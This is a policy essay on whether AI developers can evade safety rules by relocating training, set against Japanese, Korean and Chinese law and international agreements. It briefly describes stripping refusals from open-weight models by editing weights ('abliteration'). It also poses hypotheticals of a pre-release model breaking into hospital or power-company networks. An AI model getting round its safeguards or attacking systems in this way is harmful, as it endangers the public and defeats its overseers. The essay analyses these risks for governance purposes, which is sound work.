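People who worry that AI developers will move to lenient countries often merge the question of whether differences in copyright law move training across borders with the question of whether a developer can escape safety rules by moving its training. There is little sign that copyright differences have moved any frontier training. The question about safety rules would matter even if every country had the same copyright law.

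An American developer that moved its next training run from Virginia to Tokyo would improve its legal position on copyright, but its safety duties would barely change, because most of them depend on where it has customers. Wherever it trained, it could avoid the Korean and European duties only by giving up its customers there.

A rival developer that stays in Virginia may avoid more regulation. If it keeps its strongest model for its own engineers and sells only weaker ones, it has far fewer obligations to the Korean and European authorities for the strongest model.

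### What market-access rules miss

Market-access rules are hard to avoid because a company can't hide that it has customers in a country. They have much less effect on a model with no customers, or one that people run without any company's help.

A developer can use a new model to write code or run experiments before customers get it, and may never sell it. Thieves could still steal the model's weights, and the model could still do damage through the company's own systems. South Korea's AI Basic Act, China's rules on generative AI and Japan's planned duties all concern companies that provide AI to others, so none of them clearly covers a model that only its developer uses.

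Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration organised by France, on 9 November 2026. The developers among them promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Market-access rules miss those two stages, but the declaration contains no penalty for breaking the promise. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

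A government can order a company to fix its chatbot, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Users can also remove such a model's safeguards, for instance by editing its weights so that it stops refusing requests ("abliteration"). The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk but also wanted to keep the benefits of open models for research, and they set no specific limit.

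日本時事新聞 reported that members of the Japanese working group reviewing the AI law raised a harder case, an open-weight model whose developer nobody can identify. Officials would have no developer to give orders to. They could still question a Japanese company that builds the model into its product, but that company didn't train it and may know little about it. This gap matters in East Asia because many Chinese developers publish their weights, and China's draft export controls exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

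If a model being tested in California before its release broke into a hospital's computers in Osaka, Japan's planned duties would probably not apply to a developer that offers no service in Japan. At the working group's first meeting, on 28 October, some members wanted to consider emergency orders and immediate penalties where public safety is at stake. The outline the group circulated three weeks later kept penalties only for companies that ignore the government.

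G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October and discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before they release a model, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The meeting produced a non-binding chair's statement.

A developer could use any of these gaps whatever its country's copyright law. Copyright could still affect safety in three less direct ways.

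### Inspectors without access

Officials can test a model hosted on another continent if the developer lets them query it. It is much harder to find out remotely which unreleased models are running, whether the logs are complete, or whether a shutdown mechanism works. They need the developer's cooperation or access to the site to check these things. South Korea's science ministry can inspect premises, and Faisal reports that Japan's draft bill would also allow on-site inspections, though no stronger source confirms it. Neither government can send inspectors into a data centre in Virginia without American consent.

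If lenient copyright law drew training to a country with no competent regulator, officials elsewhere would lose what access they have to it. The argument is sound, but nobody has shown this has happened to a frontier model.

Japan, the country that copyright law is most likely to favour, is a poor example of the danger. It has an AI safety institute, and on 10 July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said she would strengthen the institute and revise the AI law so that the government could evaluate advanced models, according to the Prime Minister's Office. If Article 30-4 helped bring a training run to Osaka, Japanese officials might gain access they lack today.

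National security policy has cut foreigners off from AI models far more abruptly. In June 2026 Anthropic closed its users' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying the US government had demanded on security grounds that foreigners not have access to them. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), which relays Reuters, also reports that the G7 leaders then discussed letting other countries use such models through a scheme for "trusted partners". An independent tester in Tokyo who depended on ordinary access would have lost it that week, regardless of where Anthropic had trained the models or what the copyright law was there.

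American and Chinese export controls, rather than copyright law, also push Chinese developers to train models in China, where foreign inspectors have no right of entry.

### Training data that developers hide

Safety testers have good reasons to ask what a model was trained on. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers. If the data included laboratory manuals on dangerous viruses, the testers know which subjects to probe. But a list of sources would also help the Seoul novelist's lawyer, so a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to withhold the list or not to keep one.

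There is some evidence that developers behave this way. Google and ABEJA, for example, refused to answer rights holders' inquiries under Japan's disclosure code. While the broadcasters were suing Naver for using their news, the parliamentary audit revealed how much news the company had used. Other developers could reasonably conclude that what they tell a government may reach their opponents in court.

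The differences between countries may make this worse. Google faces little legal risk in Japan over ordinary pre-training, yet it still refused to answer there, possibly because an answer given in Tokyo could help a claimant in New York or Seoul. If so, a developer decides how much to disclose based on the strictest country where it could be sued, and Japan's lenient law does little to make it more open. This is an inference, because nobody has established Google's reason.

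The main evidence on the other side is that companies also want secrecy to protect their trade secrets. In November, SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, asked the Japanese working group not to require companies to disclose trade secrets beyond what a report needs. A developer with a good recipe for training data would want to hide it from competitors even if no author could sue.

Developers can also share information with testers without disclosing it to rights holders. The EU's AI Act already reserves much of the technical documentation for the authorities. A government could go further and bar anything a developer tells a safety institute from use in copyright cases, though authors would object that they need that evidence.

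In the Paris Call, the developers promised to reveal their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. The declaration doesn't mention disclosing training data, so a tester could receive everything promised and still not know whether the test was in the model's training data. Of the three ways in which copyright could affect safety, this one is the most likely to be doing some damage already, because it doesn't depend on developers relocating.

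### Governments that loosen rules to compete

A government that fears losing AI companies might loosen its copyright law, and then its safety rules for the same reason. Some companies argue for looser copyright law on these grounds, including South Korean start-ups that point to Japan, and OpenAI and Meta in the United States.

The Japanese government also worries about falling behind. In November 2026 its Regulatory Reform Promotion Council began discussing which rules hinder the use of AI and self-driving vehicles, and it aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. The working group on the AI law wrote that regulating the development and use of AI as such would not be appropriate, and that Japan need not change its policy of promoting AI for the sake of competitiveness. Concern about falling behind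 probably helps explain why the proposed penalties are so indirect.

But Japan is also the best evidence against a general race to loosen rules, because it has the most lenient copyright law of the three countries and is now adding safety duties. In June 2025, *Norms in New Technological Domains* (Ichikawa 2025) described Japan's policy as an agile "soft-law approach" that emphasized making AI systems work across borders. Seventeen months later, the government outlined a bill with penalties and left Article 30-4 unchanged.

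South Korea's record is similar. Its safety duties took effect in January 2026, the same month the strategy committee narrowed its copyright proposal after creators protested. Neither government has treated copyright and safety as one package, and neither has loosened a safety duty to match a neighbour's copyright law. In both countries, pressure to compete has mostly made new safety duties lighter, but has not stopped the government from adding them.

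### Where the three countries cooperate

In November 2024, government bodies that test AI models formed an international network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Japan and South Korea were among the founding members, but China isn't a member. The Paris signatories named the network as a way to make different countries' test results comparable. The chair's statement from the G7 ministers' October meeting lists it among the existing initiatives whose work would be useful.

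Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7. The process works mainly through a reporting framework, in which developers describe how they follow an international code of conduct and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes their answers. 春夏冬 reports that 19 organisations answered the first round in April 2025 and 31 answered the second, published in October 2026. Seven were Japanese companies in both rounds, so the number from elsewhere doubled from 12 to 24.

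The answers are easy to compare, but developers are describing themselves, and no company has to answer. A wider group of 69 countries and the European Union supports the process, including South Korea but not China.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The signatories included South Korea's Naver and Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, but no Japanese company. The second promise covers development, so it applies before release and to models that a company never sells. Both promises are voluntary, and each company sets its own limits.

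Japan is in the G7, but South Korea and China are not. G7 ministers invited South Korea to their October meeting only for the discussion of children's safety online, so it missed the discussion of AI security. The chair's statement included the option of a high-level group to coordinate work on frontier models. Digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign ministry channels now handle that work separately.

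In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to other countries about a new AI safety organisation (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The October statement leaned towards using existing bodies instead.

Prime Minister Takaichi joined the France-hosted meeting by video, called international cooperation essential and repeated that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Sources disagree on whether Japan signed the Paris Call. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Takaichi didn't sign. The Dutch government, which did sign, lists Japan among the signatories, and its list is the better evidence. South Korea, China, the United States and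 Google are not on it.

China has been building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the intergovernmental organisation, which will be based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

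The founders want AI to be beneficial, safe and fair. Those aims are compatible with the G7's, but the published summary mentions no tests, reports or inspections. If the organisation later writes its own standards for evaluating models, developers could face two sets. The organisation could also usefully become the place where governments outside the G7's circle learn about a dangerous model.

The United States and China have about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier training. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes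 "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs".

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

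An incident channel is a modest measure, but it could help when a model causes harm before release. If a Chinese model under test attacked American servers, Beijing could warn Washington even if the developer had no American customers. The channel's value depends on the developer telling Chinese officials about the accident, and on both sides being willing to admit embarrassing failures.

| | Japan | South Korea | China |
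|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | Member | Member | Not a member |
| Hiroshima AI Process | Founder; seven companies report | In the wider group of supporters | Outside it |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No company among the first sixteen | Host; Naver and Samsung signed | Zhipu AI signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signed | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not among the founders named | Not among the founders named | Founder; ratified in November |
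| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Not a party | Not a party | Party |

The table lists no instrument in which both the Chinese and Japanese governments take part. Of those listed, only the Seoul commitments have both Chinese and Korean signatories, and the signatories are companies, not governments.

### Three companies at a hearing in Tokyo

Japan's working group asked developers what they want from coordination, which is usually hard to find out. On 11 November 2026 it heard from six companies about the risks they see (including cyberattacks and terrorism), their own safety measures, and the rules they think are necessary. The Cabinet Office published the written submissions of four and withheld those of Sakana AI and OpenAI. 日本時事新聞 summarises what Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions asked for.

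None of the three raised copyright in that summary or said it would train elsewhere. This is weak evidence that they don't care about copyright, because the questions were about risk. They complained about safety rules that overlap, come too early or bind only some companies.

Anthropic wrote that voluntary efforts by developers are insufficient. It supported government oversight and clear rules for frontier developers, with binding duties to report serious incidents and file a risk report every six months. In return, it wanted one evaluation and one report to be accepted in several countries, and proposed that a report under the Hiroshima process count towards a legal duty to report.

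If the European Union, California, South Korea and Japan each wanted their own version of the six-monthly report, a developer would write eight reports a year instead of the two it would write under Anthropic's proposal. Testers are also scarce, and four institutes would learn more by running different tests than by all repeating the same biology test.

Governments would find it difficult to decide whose evaluations to accept. If Japan had to accept any partner's result, a developer could take its model to the most lenient tester. This would be another form of regulatory arbitrage, like choosing a training site for its laws. Governments can prevent it by first agreeing on minimum tests, which is what the Paris signatories mean by a common framework for evaluation. They would probably still need some local tests, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in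 Korean.

Counting Hiroshima reports towards a legal duty has a similar weakness, because developers write them for the public and nobody checks them. A government that accepted them unchanged would be treating companies' descriptions of themselves as evidence. But counting them would give more companies a reason to file, and the Japanese total has stayed at seven.

Google warned against a rigid approach and asked Japan not to impose duties before a company offers its AI. It wanted incident reports to fit the existing rules for cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. There is a reasonable case for this. Before release, a developer doesn't know how people will use a model, and a Japanese duty at that stage would in practice regulate laboratories in California. Officials who receive a report on every minor malfunction may also overlook the important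 reports.

Google's rule would not cover incidents before release or near misses. Suppose a model tries to break into a power company's network in Osaka, fails, and then succeeds against one in Seoul. Under Google's rule, the Japanese government would hear about neither. The Paris signatories, by contrast, saw value in sharing early signals of serious harm. The working group's outline is closer to the Paris position, since it calls for the government to be able to collect information when serious harm has happened or may happen. The group hasn't settled how far the duties should apply before release.

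SB Intuitions feared that if the law didn't reach services run from foreign servers, the burden would fall on companies that take precautions in Japan. It asked for rules that work the same way wherever a company is. Google similarly asked that safety standards apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it publishes its model weights.

A Japanese company has a commercial interest in having the same rules apply to its American rivals, but the fear is reasonable. The outline responds to it by covering foreign services that people use in Japan. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, thinks the government wrote the draft with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

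Writing a law that covers foreign companies is easier than enforcing it against them. If a foreign company had no staff or assets in Japan and ignored an order, the Japanese government would need help from the company's home government to enforce a penalty. The Paris signatories and the G7 ministers discussed sharing information about incidents, but the members of neither group promised to enforce one another's orders.
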